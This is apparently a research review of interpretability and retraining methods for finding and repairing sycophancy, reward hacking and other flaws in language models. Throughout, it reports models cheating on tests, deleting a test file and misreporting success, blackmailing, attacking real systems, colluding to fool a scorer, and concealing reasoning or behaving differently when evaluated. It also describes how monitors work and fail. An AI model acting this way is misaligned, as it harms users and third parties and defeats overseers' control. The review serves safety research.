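The method needs only one model because both the good and bad answers come from it, but that model must sometimes behave well on the same prompts. The approximation also assumes that the slope stays roughly constant between the feature's current level and its average level, which can be badly wrong. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore use the scores to make a shortlist and test the top 100 features by steering.

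### One feature behind two flaws

In the first case study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a model with a planted flaw. It had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. The words closest to the top-ranked features included "outrage", "murdering" and "fraudulent". Subtracting many of these features made the misaligned model behave better, and adding many of them made a separate, well-behaved model behave worse.

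The second case study is closer to sycophancy. The model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The researchers collected 148 pairs of appropriate and undesirable answers, and many of the top 100 features again steered the model toward or away from validating those beliefs.

In both cases, the attribution shortlist contained a greater number of effective features than a model-diffing shortlist of the same length, and their average effect was larger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect model diffing to do even worse after broader training, when many features change for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

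The paper doesn't name the model or say how the validation flaw arose. The flaw could have come from ordinary training, like the one that made OpenAI withdraw a GPT-4o update, or researchers could have planted it for the experiment. The result is therefore good evidence that the method works on sycophantic behaviour, but not that it works on flaws from ordinary training.

The same feature had the largest effect of any on the shortlist in both case studies. Adding it to a well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. (The first figure must mean percentage points, since that model had shown no misalignment before.) In ordinary text, the feature activates most strongly on emotionally charged political argument. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature because steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary writing.

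Oddly, a feature for inflammatory writing also makes a model validate people. The feature may push the model towards extreme statements of any kind, including emphatic agreement when a user has just stated a belief. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not test this and say only that the overlap deserves more attention.

The 53% and 40% figures measure how well the feature causes the two flaws, but Vetter and colleagues' repairs showed that a feature can cause a flaw without being a good one to subtract. The OpenAI study also did not test what the models lost when steered away from the flaws, or compare steering with retraining.

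### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) starts with concepts instead of bad answers. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each one. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports 1,000 stories per emotion. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. Each emotion's vector is the activation pattern characteristic of its stories.

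The team used prompts that differed only in a number to check that the vectors respond to more than emotional words. A user reported taking some Tylenol and asked for advice. As the dose rose towards a lethal level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

The team then gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that works only for lists with that property. The "desperate" vector rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

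Steering experiments confirmed that the vectors affect the behaviour. Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector increased reward hacking and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. The desperation direction in *Breaking Bad* had a similar effect to the "desperate" vector. The stories used to find the vectors did not need to involve programming, so a developer could build the vectors before knowing which cheats a model would discover.

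The cheating did not always show in the model's writing. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." When they added "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but the written reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical, with nothing to warn a reader.

*The Geometry of Yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises research that linked the "loving", "happy" and "calm" vectors to sycophantic behaviour. Suppressing positive emotions made the model less sycophantic but also harsher. Editing the model's warmth also changes its manner towards users who need no correcting, which resembles the problem with directions that reduce agreement in general.

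Adding the "calm" vector is therefore a risky repair. It reduces reward hacking, but the vector is also linked to sycophancy. A developer who added it to stop Claude from cheating on code might get a more flattering model, and would have to test for both reward hacking and sycophancy.

Anthropic suggests that strengthening calm could make hacky code less likely. It also proposes watching for spikes in vectors such as "desperate" as an early warning, and choosing pre-training data with healthier examples of people coping under pressure. It warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression might only teach it to hide the underlying patterns.

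The Decoder reports that people on social media criticized the emotional vocabulary, accusing Anthropic of equating human experience with technical functions. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything, and the steering results do not depend on what the vectors are called.

### Steering experiments on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners, has a long section on the model's internals. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.) One group of experiments concerned destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. The researchers took real coding sessions from inside the company, cut them off just before the destructive step, and had an early version of the model continue them with and without steering.

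Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common. Vectors for frustration and paranoia made them less common, as did persona vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". This is apparently because positive emotions led the model to act immediately, while negative emotions and careful personas made it deliberate first. Anthropic's experiment on an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 fits this explanation. The snapshot used blackmail in 22% of runs of a test designed to tempt it, and reducing its "nervous" vector raised that rate.

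Calm reduced reward hacking in one Claude model, while closely related emotions made another more reckless, but the tasks differed as well as the models. Calm may keep a model from cheating after repeated failures, whereas a little worry seems to help when it is about to delete something.

Steering can also have opposite effects at different strengths. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to sign a code change, and searched another running program's memory for them. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. When Anthropic subtracted the feature, the model stopped searching and worked on the task by ordinary means. Adding a lot of the feature also stopped the search, because the model refused the task as unsafe. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount increased the bad behaviour and adding more suppressed it.

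Anthropic's researchers believe that such features represent both the forbidden action and its wrongness, and that the wrongness has more influence on the model's behavior at high strength than at low strength. If so, a feature that is active during cheating may sometimes help prevent it. A developer who tested the feature at only one strength could easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether to remove it.

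### Watching activations during production training

The same system card describes how Anthropic used SAE features to monitor Mythos Preview while training it. The company had never applied this method on such a scale before. It has four steps:

1. Build contrasting pairs of examples for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception and distress, and use them to find the matching features.
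2. Sample transcripts from post-training at intervals, and record the highest level that each feature reaches in each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if that level is in the top 1% by comparison with a reference set.
4. Have Claude sort the flagged transcripts into groups and discard the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then review the most worrying groups.

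Because the threshold is relative, even harmless training would produce some flags. The method selects transcripts to read, but can't by itself measure how common cheating is.

In one flagged transcript, the task involved deleting some files, but a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While the model planned this, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Rewarding the solution could therefore have taught the model to ignore a restriction that it internally represented as a moral one. A check of the final answer would have missed this problem, because emptying the files counted as a valid solution. In another transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria, which it eventually found.

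Emotion vectors helped in a similar way. In one case, the model was asked to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. Its "desperate" vector rose as it kept failing, then fell when it settled for proving a trivial case, an approach it went on to repeat 56 times. Such signs of distress sometimes helped Anthropic find badly framed training tasks, which it could then fix.

Unlike Wu and Tang or Wong and colleagues, Anthropic never used the features as a direct training signal, though it sometimes acted on what the monitoring found. This removes the direct pressure on the model to evade the monitor, but people have to find and make each repair themselves.

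### Tracing cheating to its source

Mythos Preview's tendency to cheat is the closest thing in these studies to a natural flaw in a production model. To find its source, Anthropic took transcripts in which the model had misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action, and had both the pre-trained base model and the final model continue them. Post-training had increased cheating and overeager behaviour the most, while deception and destructive actions had become modestly less common. The comparison is imperfect because the base model was continuing transcripts that a post-trained model had written, and these may already have contained hints of misbehaviour.

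The researchers then looked for the features responsible for the increase, with little success. The effect of a feature often changed during post-training, so a rise in its activity could mean different things at different stages. They also found no clear relationship between how much a feature's activity had changed and how much steering with it affected behaviour.

The researchers also used a much simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour. In some cases they found examples that had directly reinforced something very similar. They conclude that at least some of these flaws have more to do with particular training data than with a general internal mechanism.

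This result is very different from OpenAI's on GPT-4o, where one feature explained much of the effect of a short fine-tuning run. Latent attribution might work better on a full post-training run like Anthropic's, since it doesn't require comparing two stages of training. Anthropic used a similar gradient method to find important features in some of its analyses, but such methods would still only identify what drives cheating in the finished model, not which part of training produced it.

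### Turning activations into text

SAE features can also give an incomplete diagnosis. In one training task, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, arguing that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The SAE showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules, but none for thinking about how a grader would react.

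A second tool, an activation verbaliser, did detect this. It is a language model that takes an activation as input and writes a description of it. On roughly 10% of the transcript's tokens, its descriptions referred to a grader, and they included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The model's own text never mentioned grading. The researchers didn't test whether this hidden pattern affected what the model did.

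A verbaliser can invent details, so its descriptions need checking. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train it together with a second model that tries to rebuild the original activation from the description alone:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat h$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$, so a description has to carry information about the activation, but some statements in it may still be false. In a test where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The flaw in this test was again planted, but Anthropic also used the tool to diagnose problems in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing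 it.

### Monitoring in place of editing

Internal analysis has become a regular part of Anthropic's safety testing. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the first to include mechanistic interpretability tools. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried several more, including SAE features. By November 2026, an investigator with access to such tools was reviewing transcripts from the safety audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge model scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that an internal state was connected to a concrete choice. On this scale, 43% of the transcripts showed the model treating the situation as a test and acting on that, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5.

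Those figures come from cheema (2026), who objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card hardly estimates how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will make any repair look better than it is.

Steering can help measure how evaluation awareness affects a model's behavior. In April, Anthropic suppressed directions for evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview and reran its audit. The model became more willing to cooperate with users who wanted to misuse it, and slightly more deceptive. This result gave a better idea of how the model might behave outside a test.

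Neither OpenAI's case studies nor these experiments on Claude describe deploying a model to customers with an internal edit in place, though a developer could do so without publishing it. Researchers used steering to test explanations and monitoring to find problems, which they then addressed in other ways.

Anthropic's plans also put monitoring first. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, but over the past year has moved towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

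One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that call for investigation, including attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

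Lindsey says the team's current priorities are monitoring misalignment that models do not put into words, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

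## Repairs by retraining, without looking inside

Developers have described several repairs that did not involve editing activations. In one of the best documented, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 that had made the model sycophantic.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out the update on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed it to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

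OpenAI explained in a longer post a few days later that the update made more use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that an honest answer normally earns 0.4 more reward than a flattering one, and that two changes each shift the balance by 0.25 towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.15, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, and training starts to favour it. A developer who tests the changes separately would see no reversal.

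OpenAI ran its usual checks before release, and the results of its automated tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new model while others kept the old one, and those who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

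The A/B test was especially unlikely to catch this flaw because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also used in training. Any flattery that the ratings encouraged would also have improved the test results.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and said this removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Neither post gives a sycophancy rate for any version, so outsiders can't tell how much the prompt change helped on its own or how sycophantic the restored version still was.

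Steering might have kept the update's other improvements, which the rollback removed. But OpenAI would have needed a sycophancy test to choose a steering direction and strength, and it could have used such a test to catch the problem before release.

Most of the changes OpenAI announced afterwards were to its testing. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or a flawed personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to have volunteers try models before release. In training, it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to refine its training methods and system prompts to discourage sycophancy.

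### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Consistency training is a more general repair than rollback. It trains a model to respond to a prompt containing the user's opinion as it would to the same prompt without the opinion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) is one of the few studies to directly compare applying this training to the model's output with applying it to its activations.

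Both versions use pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is a multiple-choice question, such as "What is 2 + 2?", and the wrapped prompt is the same question with a remark that the user likes one of the wrong answers.

The output version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), retrains the model without examining its internals. The model first answers the clean prompt, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer, word for word, to the wrapped prompt. Because the model generates its own training answers, nobody has to write them, and they don't go out of date when the developer improves the model.

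The activation version, activation consistency training (ACT), doesn't train on answers at all. It minimises the distance between the activations on the two prompts:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell,\,t}\,\bigl\| h_{\ell,t}^{\text{wrapped}} - h_{\ell,t}^{\text{clean}} \bigr\|^2$$

Here $\ell$ runs over the layers and $t$ over the tokens that both versions of the prompt share at the end. The clean activations come from a frozen copy of the original model. Unlike steering, ACT doesn't require finding a sycophancy direction, because the activations on the clean prompt serve as the target.

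The team first checked that this was a sensible target. While Gemma 2 2B read wrapped prompts, they overwrote its activations at every layer and token with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Nearly all of the remaining 14% could be coincidence. The model gets 61% of these questions right when nobody suggests an answer, so if its mistakes are spread evenly, it would pick any particular wrong option about 13% of the time. Overwriting only one layer raised avoidance to just 65%.

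They then trained five models. The largest was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a production model, with its written reasoning switched off. For the best run of each method, the table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer that the user preferred, and its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions.

| Model | Followed user: untrained | ACT | BCT | MMLU: untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 36.0% | 38.3% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
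| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 17.6% | 20.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% | 26.7% | 26.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% | 19.9% | 20.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 13.3% | 10.8% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

In the four open-weight models, the methods worked about equally well. Each reduced sycophancy by between a quarter and two fifths, with little or no loss of accuracy except for ACT in the smallest model. These improvements are larger and have fewer side effects than those in most of the steering studies, and the methods need no intervention after training.

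The results for Gemini don't support Irpan and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods reduce sycophancy equally well. BCT removed nearly a quarter of Gemini's sycophancy and lowered its MMLU score by about one point. ACT reduced sycophancy by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points. On the combined score that the researchers used to rank the models, Gemini did slightly worse after ACT than before. ACT, which works on activations, therefore helped least on the only production model in the comparison, but Gemini is a single model and had less sycophancy to remove.

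Retraining without looking inside the model can also increase sycophancy. When the team fine-tuned Gemini on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, had given to the clean questions, Gemini followed the user more often (18.6%) and its MMLU score fell to 66.4%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, worked best for Gemma 2 2B but nearly doubled Gemini's sycophancy, to 27.0%.

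Although ACT and BCT had similar effects on behaviour in the open-weight models, they changed Gemma 3 4B differently. BCT moved the activations on the two prompts further apart, even as the answers became more alike. ACT brought the activations closer together but barely raised the word-by-word probability of the clean answer. A model can therefore stop following the user's opinion while still representing it internally. Pandey similarly found that training against sycophancy left the internal signal for a false statement largely unchanged.

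The team also used both methods against jailbreaks, where the difference was much larger. On one set of harmful requests, BCT lowered the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT lowered it only to 52.2%. But BCT also made Gemini refuse more harmless requests. After BCT, Gemini answered 73.1% of a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 98.1% before training and 95.2% after ACT. Training with both losses at once gave about the same results as BCT alone.

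Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT to be either too hard to train or clearly better than BCT, because it acts more directly on the model's computation. They now think BCT is easier to use in production, since it doesn't require tools for recording activations.

Consistency training should also avoid the main problem with steering against agreement, which led Buchan's steered model to deny established facts. A model that completely ignored the user's opinion would still agree with users who were right whenever it knew the answer. This remains a prediction, because Irpan and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions. The training could also teach a model to ignore a user who knows something it doesn't, and Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests might have missed a loss of attention to detail.

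Both methods rely on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. They can't repair a model that praises bad essays regardless of the user's opinion, because its answer to the clean prompt would be flattering too.

### Following a hint without mentioning it

BCT can also make sycophancy harder to notice. The training answers come from prompts without the user's opinion, so they never mention it, and the model learns not to mention it either. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models trained this way still followed hints that they no longer acknowledged.

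The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B, both of which reason in writing before they answer. The training questions included an argument for a wrong answer. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and used this kind of hint and five others, such as a suggested answer or worked examples with mistakes. When a hint changed a model's answer to the one the hint favoured, the model mentioned the hint much less often after BCT than before, including with kinds of hint it had not been trained on.

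Part of this drop could come from the choice of questions. The researchers sampled only one answer with the hint and one without it, so on hard questions some answers probably changed by chance, and the model had no influence from the hint to mention. If BCT removed many of the changes that the hint did cause, a larger share of the remaining changes would be due to chance. But the method Imran and colleagues propose to replace BCT reduced sycophancy without a general drop in mentions, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

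Their method, rate matching, specifies only how often the model should follow the hint. For each question, the model writes 128 answers with the hint and 128 without it. Let $p$ be the share of the hinted answers that choose the favoured option, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the share without the hint. Each hinted answer then earns the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p),$$

where $T$ is 1 if that answer chooses the favoured option and 0 if it doesn't. If the model chooses that option 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it, answers that follow the hint earn −0.21 and the others earn +0.14. Once the two rates are equal, every reward is zero. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the model can go on mentioning the hint.

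BCT reduced sycophancy more than rate matching did on the kind of hint used in training. On the other kinds, the two methods did equally well in Llama. In GPT-OSS, only rate matching lowered average sycophancy, because BCT made the model much more sycophantic on the one type of hint spread over several turns of conversation.

After rate matching, the models were no less likely to mention any of the five new kinds of hint, although GPT-OSS mentioned the kind used in training less often. Rate matching needed 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT, but more than 16,000 sampled answers. Imran and colleagues didn't test ACT, so it is unclear whether training on activations would also make models less likely to mention the hint.

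### Reward hacking with the tricks supplied in advance

Developers retrain against reward hacking so that the model cheats less, and so that any cheating it does learn doesn't lead to worse behaviour elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in the company's production coding environments became misaligned on unrelated tests.

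The researchers partly planted this flaw. They used coding environments that Anthropic used in production, but they told the model about the possible cheats beforehand, either in the prompt or by training it on invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that explained them.

Outsiders can't repeat this work on Claude, so a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) rebuilt it with open models and tools. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on programming problems that allowed three cheats. One of the cheats ends the program early with a success code.

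When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to use them under most training settings. When the information about the cheats came from about 70,000 invented documents instead, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

The misalignment that followed was much less consistent. The researchers averaged the rate of misaligned behaviour over six tests adapted from Anthropic's. In the runs that learned to cheat from documents, this average ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Olmo 7B had the highest average, and about 85% of it came from one test, Frame Colleague. The model behaved badly on 65% of attempts at that test, but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions that Betley and colleagues used.

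Some of the misalignment came from something other than cheating. Training on the documents made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned even before reinforcement learning. This had not happened in Anthropic's experiment. An Olmo 7B model trained in the same way, but with the cheats disabled, also became slightly more misaligned.

The replication gives little support to inoculation prompting. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B six times with different additions to the system prompt, including requests to cheat, permission to cheat and an instruction not to. The model learned to cheat every time, and fastest when asked to. They report that misalignment on the two most sensitive tests was highest with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what the method is meant to achieve. However, they call all six variants inoculation prompts, so it isn't clear which one did worst.

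They describe these results as less clear than Anthropic's. Each prompt had only one run, and the runs used a setting that later turned out to produce less misalignment, so inoculation had less to prevent. The method may work better in larger models, but Wong and colleagues also got inconsistent results from it, so a developer can't assume one well-written prompt will be enough.

The team also found signs that its tests might understate misalignment. When the team told a cheating Olmo 32B model in the prompt that it was being evaluated, the model's misalignment fell further than when they told it to act well. The differences were small, and the team isn't confident in them.

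### Claude models that attacked real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public site from which people install most Python packages, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a real security company's database. This is reward hacking of a kind, though with far more serious consequences than rewriting a test.

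Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence against this. Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic identifies two problems: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

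Anthropic then searched its production models and training data, going back to the Claude 4 series, for the origin of the biased reasoning, but found no single root cause. Some transcripts from reinforcement learning contained biased reasoning, but such reasoning didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Analysis of the model's activations gave only weak evidence that its statements about being in a simulation didn't match its internal state.

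In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic tentatively attributes the improvement to new training environments. It also found that adding more environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

That experiment is better evidence than the comparison between models, which differ in many other ways, but it measured biased reasoning rather than attacks. The 30% figure is also hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

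These results illustrate that blind retraining can help even when nobody knows the cause of a flaw, whereas a mechanistic fix needs at least a direction or feature that affects the behaviour. But without a known cause, developers have less reason to expect an improvement to carry over to situations they haven't tested. Anthropic's audit before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 was capable of behaviour this severe, because the audit never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution.

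Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that look for sabotage or extreme recklessness in written reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because its claims about a simulation misled them. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.

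### How often current models cheat

Current models vary widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The table shows some of the results, averaged over 25 scenarios.

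| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

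The differences between neighbouring models are uncertain. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But even the top of that range is well below the 14.1% for Claude Opus 5. Cheating is also much rarer in Google's Gemini 4 models than in Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker can't show which changes in training were responsible. It does show that a mechanistic fix for cheating would now have to improve on models that cheat in only about 1% of runs, at least on tasks like these. (Sycophancy has not disappeared either: Gray Swan gives a rate of 17.0% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.)

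Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them, and it pays for the public tests itself. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Slightly older models cheated more often on cybersecurity tasks. In tests published in July 2026, UK AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules, such as by attacking a system that wasn't a target. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are lower bounds, because the language model that searched the transcripts may have missed some cases. The institute attributes the cheating largely to developers' training techniques, including alignment training,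 and not only to the models' abilities.

All these rates also depend on the setting. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how such behavior spreads, using experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents.

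Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a record of a teammate's cheat being accepted. Even when the record showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a different problem with no record of other agents' submissions. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

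In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A repair that looks nearly complete in tests of single agents could therefore fail when many copies of the model work together.

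## Why planted flaws can be easier to find and fix

The persona-feature and persona-vector repairs worked on models that had just undergone narrow fine-tuning. OpenAI's team warned that such training tends to leave unusually clear traces in the activations. Several teams have since tested this by planting flaws in different ways and measuring how easily an investigator can find them. Because they studied detection, their results are only indirect evidence about repair.

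### One aim or many

Suppose that training has $K$ aims. Each aim alone would shift the model's average activation by one unit, in a direction $d_k$ at right angles to all the others. If the aims get equal shares of the training, the total shift is

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k,$$

which has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with each of the directions. With a single aim the similarity is 1, so comparing average activations before and after training gives the flaw's direction exactly. With 100 aims it is 0.1, and 99% of the shift (by squared length) has nothing to do with the flaw. Real aims are neither equal nor perpendicular, but this is roughly why comparing two models could work well after narrow fine-tuning and badly after a full post-training run.

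Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, describe three ways narrow fine-tuning is unusual. The training loss constrains only a small part of the model's behaviour, leaving the rest free to change. The model may overrepresent the subject of the training data, even in unrelated conversations. They also suspect that what the model learns is fragile, meaning it persists less well when the context changes. Fragility would make planted flaws easier to remove as well as to find, and might be one reason OpenAI could realign its insecure-code model so easily.

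Slocum ran into the second problem when he planted false facts in models to create practice targets for auditors. The models kept bringing up the facts in conversations that were only loosely related. Two colleagues then looked at the activations and found that the models were representing the false facts before anyone had asked about them. When Slocum mixed generic text into the training data, the models still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less prominent.

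### Reading a flaw from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this observation systematically in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 model organisms built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained to treat false facts as true, six had emergent misalignment, six concealed a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

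Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, and record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens.
2. Average the difference between the two models at each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average difference into words. One way is to insert it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and see which token the model produces. Another, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step directly to the difference.
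4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests.

The results can be very clear. One Qwen2.5-7B model had learned to give risky financial advice. The words decoded from its activation differences included "stocks", "investments" and "high", even though the differences were measured on web text unrelated to finance. When the team steered the model with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

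To measure how informative this evidence was, they gave the decoded words and steered replies to an investigator, GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. When it could also ask the models five questions, it identified the broad purpose of 91% of them. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified the purpose of only 39%, even with 50 questions. The first investigator did less well on the six misaligned models. From the activation evidence alone, it reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in only three.

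The trace of narrow fine-tuning was also strong enough to stay readable when mixed with the changes from ordinary post-training. For ten of the false-fact models, the team compared the fine-tuned model with the pre-trained base model instead of the original chat model, so the difference included all of the developer's post-training. The investigator did about as well as before. Chat training on its own left little or no readable trace.

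Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. They tested this by restoring the original model's activation along the difference $\bar\delta$ and leaving everything else alone:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

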